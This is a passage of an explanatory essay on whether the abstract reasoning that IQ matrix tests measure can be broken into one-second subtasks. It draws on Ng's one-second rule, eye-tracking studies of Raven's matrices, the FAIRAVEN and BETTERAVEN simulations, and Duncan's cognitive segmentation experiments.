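# Can the abstract reasoning that IQ tests measure be broken into short subtasks?

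## What does it mean to say that abstract reasoning cannot be broken into one-second tasks?

Abstract reasoning is the ability to work out patterns and relationships in unfamiliar material and apply them to new cases. Houser (2018), in *DeepMind created an IQ test for AI*, describes it as thinking beyond the "here and now" and counts it among the key elements of general intelligence. Psychologists usually measure it in people with IQ tests. Some researchers describe an AI system by the length of the tasks it can do. A system that can do every very short mental task might then be able to do long ones by combining short ones. Plenty of office work seems to allow this, but abstract reasoning is harder to divide this way because working out what the short steps are may be most of the task.

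### What an IQ score measures

An IQ score places a person relative to other people of about the same age. Test publishers try the test on a large sample and scale the results so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15. Someone who scores 115, one standard deviation above the average, does better than about 84 percent of people. Someone who scores 130 does better than about 98 percent, and someone who scores 90 does better than about 25 percent. The scale only ranks people and has no unit of intelligence comparable to a centimetre, so two scores of 60 do not add up to one of 120.

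According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, an IQ score summarizes performance on tasks that involve memory, logic, spatial processing, mathematics and vocabulary. People who do well on one of these tend to do well on the others. Psychologists capture this tendency with a statistical factor called the general factor, or g, and still argue about whether any single thing in the brain lies behind it. They also separate fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems where learned knowledge helps little, from crystallized intelligence, the use of what a person has already learned. The claim that abstract reasoning cannot be broken into one-second tasks is about fluid intelligence. A vocabulary question, by contrast, draws mostly on crystallized intelligence, because the test-taker either knows the word or doesn't, and can often answer within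 about a second.

A machine's skill at quick recall or recognition is weak evidence about how well it reasons, although in people g makes it reasonable to guess at reasoning from vocabulary. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard psychological model of human abilities, to split general intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. It adapts human tests to each domain. The AI systems of the time had a "jagged" profile, good in some domains and poor in others.

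The best-known test of fluid intelligence is the matrix problem, a grid of figures with one missing. The test-taker works out the rules that govern the rows and columns, then uses them to fill the gap. In a simple example with three rows and three columns, the top row shows a circle with one dot in it, a square with two dots and a triangle with three. The middle row shows a square with one dot, a triangle with two and a circle with three. The bottom row shows a triangle with one dot, a circle with two and an empty cell. The missing figure is a square with three dots, because every row has each shape once and the number of dots goes up by one from left to right. Harder problems have more rules or more unusual ones. For example, the third figure in a row might contain only the lines that appear in just one of the first two. It can also be unclear which part of one figure corresponds to which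 part of the next.

Now suppose a helper says, "Ignore the dots. Which shape is missing from the bottom row?" and then, "Ignore the shapes. How many dots come next?" Almost anyone can answer each question in about a second. The helper has supplied a *given decomposition*, a split into subtasks provided to the solver. An ordinary test-taker needs a *found decomposition*, a split that the solver has to discover. Nobody tells them to look at shapes and dots, or that the two follow separate rules. Test designers withhold this information on purpose, since a problem that came with its procedure would measure how well people follow instructions.

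### Why one second

The one-second threshold appears in discussions of AI largely because of a rule of thumb for business executives that Andrew Ng published in *Harvard Business Review*. Ng had led the Google Brain research team and was then running AI at the Chinese company Baidu. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now*, Ng (2016) proposed that AI could probably take over, now or soon, any mental task that takes an ordinary person "less than one second of thought". His examples were spotting suspicious behaviour on security video, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts online.

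The rule described what the technology of the time could do. Ng wrote that almost all recent progress had come from systems trained on many pairs of an input A and a simple response B, which could then quickly produce B when given A. People take roughly a second to give a response of that sort, before they start working anything out. Ng also wrote that human intelligence does much more than turn A into B, and that one-second tasks are often part of a larger process whose linkages somebody still has to figure out. He did not claim that longer tasks reduce to one-second tasks. In a talk the next year, *The State of Artificial Intelligence*, he broadened the rule to "anything" that a typical person can do with less than a second of thinking.

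Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a critic of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), thought that Ng's rule overstated what AI could do even on one-second tasks. In a 2017 lecture, *Artificial General Intelligence*, he discussed pictures that people describe with little trouble. Google's captioning system had mistaken a no-parking sign covered in stickers for a refrigerator full of food and drinks. Marcus conceded that his audience might need a while to make out the sign, which makes this example weaker than his others. AlexNet, a celebrated image-recognition network, labelled a pattern of stripes a school bus. And a person who sees a photograph of a dog bench-pressing a barbell immediately notices that this is unusual, which takes more than naming the dog and the barbell. Marcus then revised Ng's rule to say that AI has "a fighting chance" at a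 one-second task if developers can gather an enormous amount of directly relevant data, if the test cases are not too different from the training cases, and if the domain does not change much over time.

Marcus returned to Ng's rule at least twice. In Nautilus, he used it to illustrate the idea that deep learning could reach general intelligence by itself with a little more time and data, a much stronger claim than Ng had made. In 2019, in The Gradient's *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation*, he granted that the rule had held for closed-ended problems such as board games, where simulation can produce as much data as needed, but said it had failed for open-ended ones such as understanding conversation. The conversation example is now badly out of date. The condition that new problems resemble the training data still matters here, because fluid intelligence is by definition the ability to handle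 problems for which past examples help little.

Marcus and Ng disagreed about whether machines can do what people do in a second. Even if Ng was entirely right and a machine could do every one-second task, we still wouldn't know whether solving a matrix problem can be broken into such tasks.

### The argument from the speed of neurons

An older and more principled reason to treat very short tasks as special comes from connectionism, the study of computation by large networks of simple, neuron-like units. The computer scientist Jerome Feldman was developing this approach in the 1980s, at first with Dana Ballard. In *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (1987), Feldman, Fanty and colleagues note that people can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds over its basic operation, so the brain has time for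 only about a hundred sequential steps. The best AI programs of the period needed millions of steps for the same tasks and were far less general. Feldman and colleagues called the limit of a hundred steps the "hundred-step-rule" and took it as a constraint on any model of behaviour. To stay within it, the brain must do much of the work in parallel.

Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI, applies this constraint to artificial neural networks in *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning* (January 2015). He reasons that a neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, so neurons can fire only about ten times in sequence in a tenth of a second. An artificial network also works in sequence, layer by layer, with many units active in parallel within each layer, so a large network of ten layers should be able to do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second. Guerzhoy (2016) calls this "The Deep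 Learning Hypothesis" in *Overview*, a set of course slides that draws on Sutskever's article. A full second allows 100 sequential steps at Sutskever's firing rate and 200 at Feldman's five milliseconds a step, which is close agreement for such rough figures.

Sutskever warned that the argument was a plausible hypothesis, not a scientific fact, because a real neuron may be much more or much less powerful than an artificial one. Others had doubted the step-counting itself. Chater and Oaksford, who put the limit at about a hundred serial steps for any mental process under a second, quote a reply from defenders of classical AI, which treats thought as the manipulation of symbols by rules. The defenders reply that the limit refutes only the absurd idea that the brain runs its programs the way an electronic computer does. According to a philosophy course page at the University of Hong Kong, the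 count also depends on what one calls a step. Pressing "print" is one step for the user but many for the computer, which has to print one letter after another.

What counts as a one-second task also varies, because practice can compress a long chain of steps into one short step. A chess master takes in at a glance a position that a beginner needs minutes to work through. Sutskever relied on this when he argued that if even one person in the world had the expertise to do a complex task in a fraction of a second, that was strong evidence that a network could do it. Such cases make it harder to judge whether reasoning can be broken into short tasks, because with enough practice almost any task might count as short. A one-second task here therefore means one that a *typical* person completes in about a second of thought.

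A one-second slice of thinking becomes a one-second task only when somebody specifies what goes in and what should come out. This is difficult because each slice starts from the state of mind that the previous one left behind, including half-formed hunches, and nobody could write all of that down for someone else. Taken at face value, the neuron argument seems to show that all reasoning decomposes, since if a network of a hundred or so layers can match each second of thought, sixty of them in a row should match a minute. But the argument only divides thinking into slices, without specifying the tasks. In an interview with David Beyer, Sutskever said that depth is the sequential part of a network, and that models capable of more sequential computation could express more intricate algorithms. Depth therefore gives a machine room for long reasoning but doesn't determine which steps it should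 take.

### Three meanings of "can be decomposed"

The claim is that a system, or a group of people, could do every one-second task as well as a typical person and still fail at abstract reasoning, however many of those tasks it did in a row. The most closely related ideas are Richard Ngo's definition of general intelligence by task length in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the reply that finding the decomposition is the hard part, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's doubt that many workers with an IQ of 90 could together match one much abler thinker. Whether the claim is true depends heavily on what counts as breaking a problem into subtasks.

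In the weakest sense, a problem can be broken into one-second tasks if someone can write out its finished solution as a list of short steps. The grid of shapes and dots easily meets this standard. A problem would fail only if it had a step that could not be divided into shorter ones, as when a solver stares at the page for forty seconds, sees the answer, and can report nothing from the time in between. Meeting this standard shows little, though. The way out of a maze is also a list of short steps (left, right, right again), but the list for one maze doesn't help with the next.

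A much stronger claim is that a solver can *find* the steps without already having the ability that the test is meant to measure. An experiment by Sutskever shows that a problem can split perfectly into tiny steps without a learner finding them. The parity problem asks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A person can keep a running answer and flip it at each 1, and each flip takes less than a second. Sutskever trained neural networks to give the answer for the whole string at once, showing them only questions and answers. He succeeded with strings of 25 and 29 digits but never with 31. His explanation was that a network first learns the most obvious correlations between question and answer and builds on those, whereas parity has none. He noted that his failure did not prove longer strings impossible.

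The best argument that solvers can find the steps in matrix problems is that they can simply search for them. Suppose a solver keeps a list of four features (shape, number, size, shading) and five kinds of rule, which makes twenty pairings. If checking one pairing against the complete rows takes five seconds, the solver can check them all in under two minutes without needing insight. But if someone else wrote the list, the solver has still been given the decomposition, though indirectly. And if the next problem depends on a feature that is not on the list, such as the outline that two overlapping figures make together, the search never reaches the answer. The argument therefore depends largely on whether one fixed list that anyone could learn works for new problems, or whether new problems keep requiring additions to it.

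In the most demanding sense, a problem can be broken into short tasks if isolated workers, each with a short time and one part of the problem, can together reach the solution. A single reasoner carries results from one step to the next in working memory, the small store in which a person holds and combines information while thinking, but isolated workers have only what is on the note in front of them. Isolated workers can solve the example grid because it is a separable problem, one whose parts can each be solved without knowing the answers to the others. One worker finds "square", another finds "three dots", and a third puts them together. If nobody could tell what counts as a feature until they had guessed the rule, neither of the first two workers could begin without the other's answer.

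Who divides the problem also matters. If a manager understood the grid and wrote the two questions, then the manager did the abstract reasoning, and the workers' success only confirms that a list of short steps exists. If the workers devised the split themselves, working one second at a time, and none of them could solve the problem alone, they would have shown that abstract reasoning can be broken up in all of these senses.

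## What steps does a person take in solving an IQ-test problem, and how long do they last?

Psychologists can time where people look, what they say aloud and, on a computer, what they click as they solve a matrix problem. For *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990) tracked the eyes of 12 Carnegie Mellon students and asked them to think aloud as they worked on 34 problems from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a matrix test for adults of higher ability. One of the easiest problems is enough to show the steps.

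### One problem from start to finish

Every cell of the grid except the bottom right one contains a geometric figure with a line through it, and the test-taker picks the missing figure from eight options. The figures follow three rules. Each row has one diamond, one square and one triangle. Each row also has one dark, one striped and one clear line. The lines are vertical in the top row, horizontal in the middle row and slanted in the bottom row.

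The solver first has to notice a feature. They look from the first cell to the second and see a diamond and then a square, so shape varies. A comparison like this takes about a second. Then they guess a rule, perhaps that every row has one of each shape. This may also take about a second for someone who knows this kind of pattern, but minutes for someone who has never thought of it. To test the guess, the solver looks across the middle row and finds the same three shapes, which takes another second or two. The bottom row already has a triangle and a diamond, so the missing shape is a square.

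Working out "square" takes about a second, but the solver has to keep it in working memory until the end, while they go through the same routine for the shading of the lines and then for their direction. They also have to remember which features they have already explained, or they will stop too early. Two of the wrong options contain a square with the wrong line, so a person who has found only the rule for shapes might well choose one of them. Finally, the solver combines the three partial answers into a square with a dark, slanted line and looks for it among the options.

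Carpenter and colleagues print the full record of one student working on a problem with the same three rules but different figures. The student looked at a cell or an option 60 times, for a total of about 23 seconds. Near the end, one look at an option lasted 1.9 seconds, but no other gaze lasted longer than 0.7 seconds. The first 16 gazes, which took almost seven seconds in total, moved back and forth between the cells of the top row. The student named the three shapes after about five seconds, the shading of the lines after about eleven and their direction after about twelve, but did not say what the missing shape should be until nearly twenty. The student seems to have collected all the rules first and then applied them to the bottom row together, instead of settling one feature before starting on the next, as in the tidy version above.

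Almost every gaze lasts well under a second, but a gaze alone is only part of a person's thinking and not a task. In *Problem-Solving and Intelligence*, Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann describe how a person solves a Raven problem by forming hypotheses about how the figures change across rows and down columns, then testing them. With a hypothesis to test, the person looks at the top middle cell to answer a specific question.

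On harder problems, it can take a long time to find a hypothesis worth testing. In one problem that Carpenter and colleagues adapted from the test, the cells contain rectangles, dark curves and straight lines. Most people would assume that one rule governs the rectangles, another the curves and another the lines, but the number and direction of each kind of figure vary without any order. The solver has to try other groupings until they group the figures by direction. Then the horizontal figures follow two simple rules, one for their number and one for their kind, and the vertical figures follow the same two. The solver can confirm a grouping only by finding a rule that works for it. On problems with misleading or ambiguous groupings, 74 percent of the students' errors came with signs that they had matched up the wrong figures or could not match them at all.

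An isolated worker assigned to "the rectangles" could work perfectly and find nothing, since the rectangles were the wrong thing to assign.

### How long a rule takes

The students stated their rules one at a time. On problems with two rules, they took about 10 seconds on average to state the first and another 10 to state the second. On problems with three rules, the average interval was about 24 seconds. These counts leave out rules under which a feature stays the same along a row, because students often did not mention them. The figures come from only seven problems, and people may state a rule some time after they find it. Still, the intervals are much longer than it takes to say a rule, and each rule took more than twice as long to find on problems with three rules as on problems with two.

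People spent the extra time on additional short steps. As the number of rules rose from one to three, sweeps along a row or column rose from 7.2 to 25, and back-and-forth comparisons between two cells rose from 2.3 to 16.2. But each comparison took about the same number of glances, however many rules the problem had. This is good evidence that problems can be decomposed in the weakest sense, which is that the solution to a hard problem contains much the same small pieces as the solution to an easy one, only many more of them.

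If abstract reasoning can be broken into short subtasks, people who score higher might just do each one faster. Robert Sternberg's componential analysis, published in 1977, offered a way to check this. It splits the solution of an analogy into component processes, so that researchers can compare a person's speed at each one with their performance on harder reasoning tests. To solve "glove is to hand as sock is to what?", a person infers the relation between glove and hand, maps it onto sock, and verifies that "foot" fits. Analogies made of geometric figures can be split up in a similar way. Mulholland, Pellegrino and Glaser found in 1980 that people took longer and made more errors on these as the number of operations increased.

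This works well as a description of how people solve analogies, but it has done less well at explaining who is good at reasoning. According to Carpenter and colleagues, Sternberg and Gardner found in 1983 that a measure of speed based on several kinds of inference correlated with reasoning ability. But Sternberg in 1977, and Mulholland and colleagues in a separate study, found no significant link between the speed of particular steps and performance on a more complex reasoning task. Carpenter and colleagues concluded that a person needs to do the small steps with some efficiency, to free working memory for the rest, but that speed at any one step probably does not determine the score.

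### Two programs that solve Raven's problems

Carpenter and colleagues wrote two computer programs to test whether their list of steps was enough to solve the problems. FAIRAVEN simulates the median student in their sample, and BETTERAVEN simulates one of the best. Both programs consist of small if-then instructions, each of which applies whenever the information it requires is in the program's working memory.

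FAIRAVEN solves the diamond problem much as the student did. It reads the first two cells and pairs the two lines because they have the same name, then pairs the diamond with the square because they are left over. It compares the members of each pair, adds the third cell, and checks whether the pattern of similarities and differences fits one of its four kinds of rule. It goes over the row again for each further feature, repeats the process on the middle row, generalizes the rules, and applies them to the bottom row. FAIRAVEN solved 23 of the 34 problems, the same as the median student, and tended to fail on the problems the students found hard.

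FAIRAVEN failed some problems because it lacked a rule for figures that appear in two of the three cells in a row, with nothing in their place in the third. It also could not backtrack after pairing the wrong figures. When a problem had three or four rules, it worked on all of them at once and could not keep track of them.

BETTERAVEN has the missing rule and can match a figure with an empty place. Its other main addition is a goal monitor, a set of 15 instructions that manage a list of goals. The top goal is to solve the problem, the next one down is to find all the rules in the top row, and the one below that is to compare neighbouring cells. The monitor allows work on only one rule at a time, in a fixed order of priority. It records which goals the program has reached, and if a guess fails, it returns to an earlier point and tries another. Carpenter and colleagues call this goal management,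 which means creating subgoals, tracking which have succeeded or failed, and setting new ones. BETTERAVEN solved 32 of the 34 problems. The other two did not fit any of the five kinds of rule the researchers had identified.

To find out how much each addition contributed, Carpenter and colleagues then weakened BETTERAVEN in different ways. Without the extra rule, it failed nine more problems, which lowered its score to FAIRAVEN's. Other versions kept the rule but had to store rules and goals in the same limited memory. A version that could hold five rules before losing goals solved 28 problems, one that could hold four solved 24, and one that could hold three solved 21. The effects of the two additions are hard to separate completely, because the problems that needed the extra rule usually also required keeping track of several rules.

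People seem to depend on goal management even when they are taught the method. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a pile of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Hambrick and colleagues give it as the classic example of a well-structured problem, one in which both the goal and the path to it are clearly specified. Carpenter and colleagues taught 45 students to move the largest disk by first clearing away the pile on top of it, to move that pile by first clearing away the disks on top of its largest disk, and so on. The computer signalled each wrong move, and the student had to take it back at once. Students who made more errors on the puzzle also tended to make more on Raven's test, with a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Errors on the puzzle were most common on moves that required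 the student to set up new subgoals.

These students were given a decomposition and still differed widely, because each had to carry it out alone and keep track of their place in it. However, the correlation partly depended on the lowest scorers, and fell to 0.57 without them. Carpenter and colleagues also admit that the strategy requires some abstraction, since the player has to recognise the same kind of pile in many different arrangements.

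The programs leave out a large part of what a test-taker does. They were given the kinds of rule and only had to recognise which ones applied. They were also given descriptions of the figures instead of having to see them. The researchers had asked a separate group of people to describe each cell in words, and typed in the most common descriptions, such as "a square" and "a striped line". So people had already done a good part of the decomposition for the programs. Carpenter and colleagues reply that every student could state most of these rules on at least some problems, so good students differed from average ones in recognising a rule among everything else that varied, not in knowing the rules. This seems right for these 34 problems, except for the rule that FAIRAVEN lacked. But as Carpenter and colleagues say, BETTERAVEN cannot come up with all the kinds of abstract rule that a person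 might meet in such tests.

A single problem can have more than one correct list of steps. If a row shows arrows pointing to twelve o'clock, four o'clock and eight o'clock, a solver can reach the right answer by noting either that each row contains these three directions or that the arrow turns a third of a circle each time. On problems where students used both kinds of description, those who described a change made errors 31 percent of the time, and those who only listed the values made errors 53 percent of the time. The highest scorers described changes 3.6 times as often as they listed values, while the lowest scorers did each about equally often. These data don't show whether seeing the change causes success or is merely a sign of ability.

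### Moving from one rule to the next

Twelve students are too few to say much about how people differ in the order of their steps. Psychologists at Saarland University in Germany have studied this in larger groups, using matrix problems in which the test-taker builds the missing figure from a kit of symbols. This makes it hard to guess the answer from the options. It also lets the computer record and time every click, so the researchers can tell when a person moves from one rule to another and whether they had finished the first.

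*Rethinking rule diversity in figural matrices* (Weber, Jelen and colleagues, April 2026) cites two of the group's earlier results. In 2023, the group found that people who more often jumped to another rule before finishing the current one had lower scores (correlation −0.54). In 2025, they measured the gap between working on one rule and the next, and used it to separate people who went rule by rule from people who jumped around. Among those who went rule by rule, shorter gaps went with higher scores (correlation −0.51).

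An ordinary matrix problem uses each kind of rule only once, so the solver has to drop one rule and take up a different one, and this switch might account for much of the pause. To test this, Weber and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 problems with three to five rules each, in which some kinds of rule repeated. For example, a person might go from a rule that rotates lines to one that adds rectangles together, then to another that adds circles together. The researchers recruited 302 people and analysed the data of 209, who had up to 75 seconds for each problem and took 56 seconds on average.

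The average gap between rules was 11.8 seconds. It was 12.3 seconds when the next rule was of a different kind and 11.2 seconds when it was of the same kind. Switching therefore added only about one second, and people must have spent the other eleven on something else. Weber and colleagues think that people use the gap to construct part of the solution in their heads. If so, the gap contains a whole round of noticing, guessing and testing rather than a single one-second task. People were also not significantly more accurate when a rule repeated. Having just used a rule apparently does little to help a person see that it applies again to other figures. This fits the finding from 1990 that the difficulty lay in recognising familiar rules.

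A follow-up experiment with 258 people (out of 307 recruited) compared a test of 12 ordinary problems with a test of 12 problems that allowed repeated rules. Scores on the two tests correlated at 0.87, and both predicted school grades equally well. What such a test measures seems to depend little on whether the rules within a problem are all different.

In the first experiment, 172 people worked mostly rule by rule and 37 did not. The 172 paused longer between rules than the others, but within this group, people with shorter pauses scored higher, as in the 2025 study. Presumably it helps to pause until you have worked out the next rule, and people who work it out sooner do better.

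These correlations do not show that working in order makes people reason better. A person may jump to another rule because they cannot find the current one, so the difficulty may cause the jumping. The 75-second limit also favours people with short gaps, because they have time for more rules. Weber and colleagues used both gaps and test scores to sort people into the two groups, so the groups are not independent of the ability they are supposed to help explain. A log of clicks also does not record when a person silently works out one rule while still busy with another.

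### The time before the first move

Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, recorded people solving a different kind of reasoning puzzle in similar detail. They used 75 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection designed to test abstract reasoning in AI systems. An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after". The solver has to infer the rule that turns one into the other and then draw the "after" for a new grid. In one puzzle, for example, every connected group of fewer than three squares of the same colour turns green. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a solver cannot go through a short list of familiar kinds of rule, as FAIRAVEN does.

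Forty people worked on the puzzles under supervision by video call, and 220 worked on them online. With three attempts at each puzzle, the first group solved about 90 percent and the second about 80 percent. Before they changed a single square, the supervised group waited 22.3 seconds on average. Even on the 24 puzzles that they solved without exception, they waited 15.6 seconds. Online, the median wait was 25 seconds. (The mean was 52.7, but a few enormous values inflate it, and people online could take breaks whenever they liked.)

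People waited longer before drawing the answer to harder puzzles, with a correlation of 0.52 between difficulty and waiting time in the supervised group and 0.69 online. Difficulty had no significant relation to the size of the grid, the number of changes needed to draw the answer, or the number of unnecessary changes people made. Drawing the answer is a long task made of very short ones, since each click colours a square or a few squares. But almost all the difficulty comes before the drawing starts, in a stretch of about 20 seconds that can't be divided further using the log.

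Ahn and colleagues also report that people's solutions differed more on harder puzzles, with a correlation of −0.83 between difficulty and the overlap in their changes to the grid. They take this as a sign that people used more varied strategies. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because their measure counts only which squares people coloured and how, not the order in which they did so. People give more wrong answers on hard puzzles, and two people who draw different wrong answers will overlap less even if they reasoned in the same order. The Saarland data on jumps between rules are better evidence that people order their steps differently.

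Practice did not make the rules easier to find. Over the two-hour online session, people started drawing sooner, but their accuracy fell slightly. They may have been tired. Practice would also help little if people spend their time finding the steps for each new rule, because the steps that worked for the last puzzle are of little use for the next.

A person's solution can be written out as steps, which range from glances of a few tenths of a second to searches for a rule that take ten seconds or much longer. The list leaves out the solver's wrong groupings and abandoned guesses, and the solver did not have it when they began. Experiments such as John Duncan's, which present the problem already split into parts, can test whether a weaker solver given the list would do as well as a stronger one.

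## Does the difficulty disappear when the problem is split in advance?

The neuroscientist John Duncan thinks that tests of fluid intelligence mostly measure how well people divide a problem into parts, an ability he calls cognitive segmentation. If he is right, people who do badly on matrix problems can do most of the small steps but fail to separate them, so they should do much better when someone else separates them. Duncan, Chylinski, Mitchell and Bhandari tested this with adults in *Complexity and compositionality in fluid intelligence* (2017), and people with low fluid intelligence improved greatly. However, the problems split cleanly into parts, which limits what the result shows about abstract reasoning in general.

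### The same problem in two layouts

O'Brien, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood* that an ordinary matrix problem tests memory and the ability to combine partial answers, as well as the ability to find the rules. Duncan's team wanted a test whose only serious demand was breaking the problem up.

Each problem was a grid with two rows and two columns, with the bottom right cell empty. Each of the other cells contained a small circle with three shapes attached, and the shape in each position followed its own rule. Suppose the top left cell has a triangle to the left of the circle, a square above it and a cross to the right. In the same positions, the top right cell has a triangle, a diamond and a cross, and the bottom left cell has a star, a square and an arrow. From left to right, only the shape above the circle changes, from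 a square to a diamond, so the missing cell has a star, a diamond and an arrow.

People saw some problems in this combined layout and others in a separated layout, with one grid for each of the three shapes. In the example, one grid would contain two triangles followed by a star, and almost anyone can see that a second star comes next. The separated layout splits the problem in advance without using words or hinting at the rule. It only stops the other shapes from getting in the way.

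In both layouts, people drew the missing figure instead of choosing it from options. They could solve one shape, draw it and forget about it, whereas someone choosing among options has to remember the partial answers and combine them. One experiment also had no time limit, so people could not fail just by being slow. Drawing the answer probably doesn't make the test a worse measure of fluid intelligence. Chuderski (2022), in *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations*, reports that matrix tests were more valid measures when people had to construct the answer. Options let a test-taker work out part of the pattern, eliminate the obviously wrong answers and pick from the rest.

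There were ten problems in each layout. Adults with low fluid intelligence did poorly on the combined problems, even though they had little to remember and no need to hurry. Most of their errors disappeared on the separated problems, while people with high fluid intelligence gained less. According to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Cognitive segmentation and fluid intelligence* (2017), performance on the new test correlated strongly with scores on the Cattell Culture Fair, a traditional test of fluid intelligence.

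The difference in gains is less informative than it sounds, because someone who already draws nearly every shape correctly has little room to improve. How well the low scorers did in the end matters more. Separate grids would not have helped them if they had been unable to see that a star should follow a star. They evidently could do the small steps but failed when the same steps were mixed together.

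### Children aged six to ten

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the experiment with 115 children from four primary schools in the Republic of Ireland. Each child solved ten combined problems and ten different separated ones, with no time limit. Children earned one point for each correct shape, up to 30 in each layout. On average, they got 56% of the shapes right in the combined layout and 89% in the separated one. That is about 13 errors in the combined layout and about three in the separated one, or roughly three quarters fewer.

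The score of 0.56 may be only slightly better than guessing. In the most common kind of error, a child drew a shape that appeared in the grid but was the wrong one, such as a triangle where the star should go. If each shape had only one such alternative, as the researchers' error categories suggest, a child choosing between the two at random would get about half right. IQ tests give no credit for an answer that is two thirds correct. If errors fell independently on the three shapes, children would complete about 18 percent of whole problems correctly in the combined layout and about 70 percent in the separated one. These figures are rough, because some children make many more errors than others. Still, a series of easy steps can fail fairly often even when each step usually succeeds.

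Adults with lower fluid intelligence gained more from the separated layout than other adults did, but this was not true of children. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that all children of this age, like adults with low fluid intelligence, struggle to split a problem without help. On this view, only adults with higher fluid intelligence split problems spontaneously, so they have less to gain from the layout.

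This explanation is plausible, but children with higher fluid intelligence still did better in the separated layout, and the correlation was nearly as high there (0.37) as in the combined layout (0.40). If the test of fluid intelligence had mostly measured splitting, the correlation should have fallen more once the children no longer had to split anything. Many children were also close to a perfect score in the separated layout, which normally weakens a correlation. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference between the two correlations. Still, fluid intelligence in these children seems to include more than finding the parts, perhaps a better grasp of how such grids work or steadier attention.

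The order of the two layouts made no difference. About half of the children did the separated problems first, and they did no better on the combined problems than the others. The experimenter had also worked through examples with every child, pointing to one shape in the top left cell and then to the corresponding shape in the next cell, asking what should happen in the bottom row, then repeating this for the next shape. The children knew to take one shape at a time, but they often failed to do so on a new combined problem, as did adults with low fluid intelligence in Duncan's study.

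O'Brien and colleagues point out that this teaching may explain why the order didn't matter, since children in both groups had already heard the advice. Longer practice might have helped more. But the result suggests that learning a general method for splitting problems helps much less than being given a problem that is already split. Someone who knows the method still has to apply it to each new figure, just as the students who learned a strategy for the Tower of Hanoi still had to keep track of their place in it.

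It is not clear that even the separated problems consisted of one-second tasks. Children took an average of 6.8 seconds before their first pen stroke in the separated layout, compared with 11.5 seconds in the combined one. Some of this time went on looking over the page and getting ready to draw, and a child may have worked out more than one shape before starting. But if the children had solved all three shapes in those 6.8 seconds, that would still be more than two seconds per shape. Adults are presumably quicker, and the one-second threshold is about typical people, not six-year-olds. Children took about 30 seconds from seeing a problem to finishing the drawing in either layout. The separated layout did not make them faster overall partly because they left out fewer shapes.

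### How much work a split saves

Splitting a problem can help so much because it leaves far fewer possibilities to check. Suppose a problem has three features, and the solver knows four rules that each feature might follow. A solver who treats the figures as wholes has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of rules to consider, while one who takes one feature at a time needs at most 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 checks. The difference grows quickly as features are added. With five features, there are 1,024 combinations but at most 20 checks.

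A separable matrix problem is like a combination lock whose dials each click at the right position. If the lock has three dials with four positions each, a thief needs at most 12 attempts. Without the clicks, the thief may need 64, because the lock opens only when all three dials are right. In the matrix problem, the complete row lets the solver check each feature separately. They can confirm that the shape on the left stays the same without knowing anything about the other two shapes.

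The arithmetic explains why the same person can find a problem very hard in one form and very easy in another, even though the rules are the same. Nobody actually goes through 64 combinations one at a time, however, and the children's errors suggest confusion about where to look more than a long search.

The saving depends on being able to check each feature separately. Suppose that the shapes in a row move from cell to cell and carry their shading with them. The solver can't tell how the shading changes until they know which shape went where. If the shapes have different outlines, a single solver needs no extra checks. They work out the movement first, with at most four checks, then use it to work out the shading, with at most four more. But in a team of isolated workers, the one assigned to the shading doesn't know how the shapes moved, so they would have to prepare an answer for each of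 the four possible movements, which takes 16 checks.

If all the shapes have the same outline, only the shading shows which one went where, so the solver can no longer confirm the movement first. Any solver then has to guess a movement and a shading rule together and check whether the pair fits, with up to 16 pairs to try. If the third feature depends on the other two in the same way, there are again 64 combinations to consider, and splitting the problem saves nothing.

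Something similar happens when the solver doesn't know what the features are. If three cells in a row each contain three figures, there are 27 ways to choose one figure from each cell. Trying four rules on each choice may take 108 checks instead of 12. Carpenter and colleagues' students had roughly this trouble with the rectangles, curves and lines, but they also had to think of grouping the figures by direction, which was not on any list. People who took Duncan's test probably had much less of this trouble, because the circle in every cell made it easy to see which shapes corresponded.

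Most problems outside a laboratory are only partly separable. Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and human problem-solving, described many complex systems as *nearly decomposable*, meaning that the elements within each part affect one another strongly, but the parts affect one another only weakly. A company is a rough example, since people in the accounts department deal with each other all day and with the warehouse only now and then. One can understand each part fairly well by itself for a while, and then correct for the influence of the others. Similarly, a solver can make a provisional start on each part of a nearly decomposable problem and revise it later. If isolated workers handle the parts, somebody has to pass the revisions between them.

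For problems whose parts depend heavily on each other, psychologists use a measure called relational complexity, which is associated with Graeme Halford. It is the number of interdependent elements a person has to consider at the same time. Kroger and colleagues (2002), in *Recruitment of Anterior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex in Human Reasoning*, give the example of deciding whether an animal is dangerous, which depends on its species, its size, its distance from you and how close you are to shelter. A bear is dangerous at ten metres but not at two kilometres, and even at ten metres the danger depends greatly on whether you are standing in the doorway of a cabin. If four people each knew only one of these facts, they could not judge the danger separately and then add up their verdicts.

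Kroger and colleagues used brain scans and problems like Raven's to look for regions that respond when relational complexity is high. They defined a problem's complexity as the number of dimensions a person must integrate to fill in the missing cell, so a problem with three features has a complexity of three. Duncan would treat the same problem as three separate problems with one feature each. His description seems right for his own items, because the rules are independent and the person combines the answers by drawing them in the same box. Someone choosing from a set of options must combine the features at the end, though the rules are still separate. Kroger and colleagues' count fits best when the rules depend on one another. In that case, giving each feature its own grid would remove information needed to solve the problem.

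### Knowing a rule and not following it

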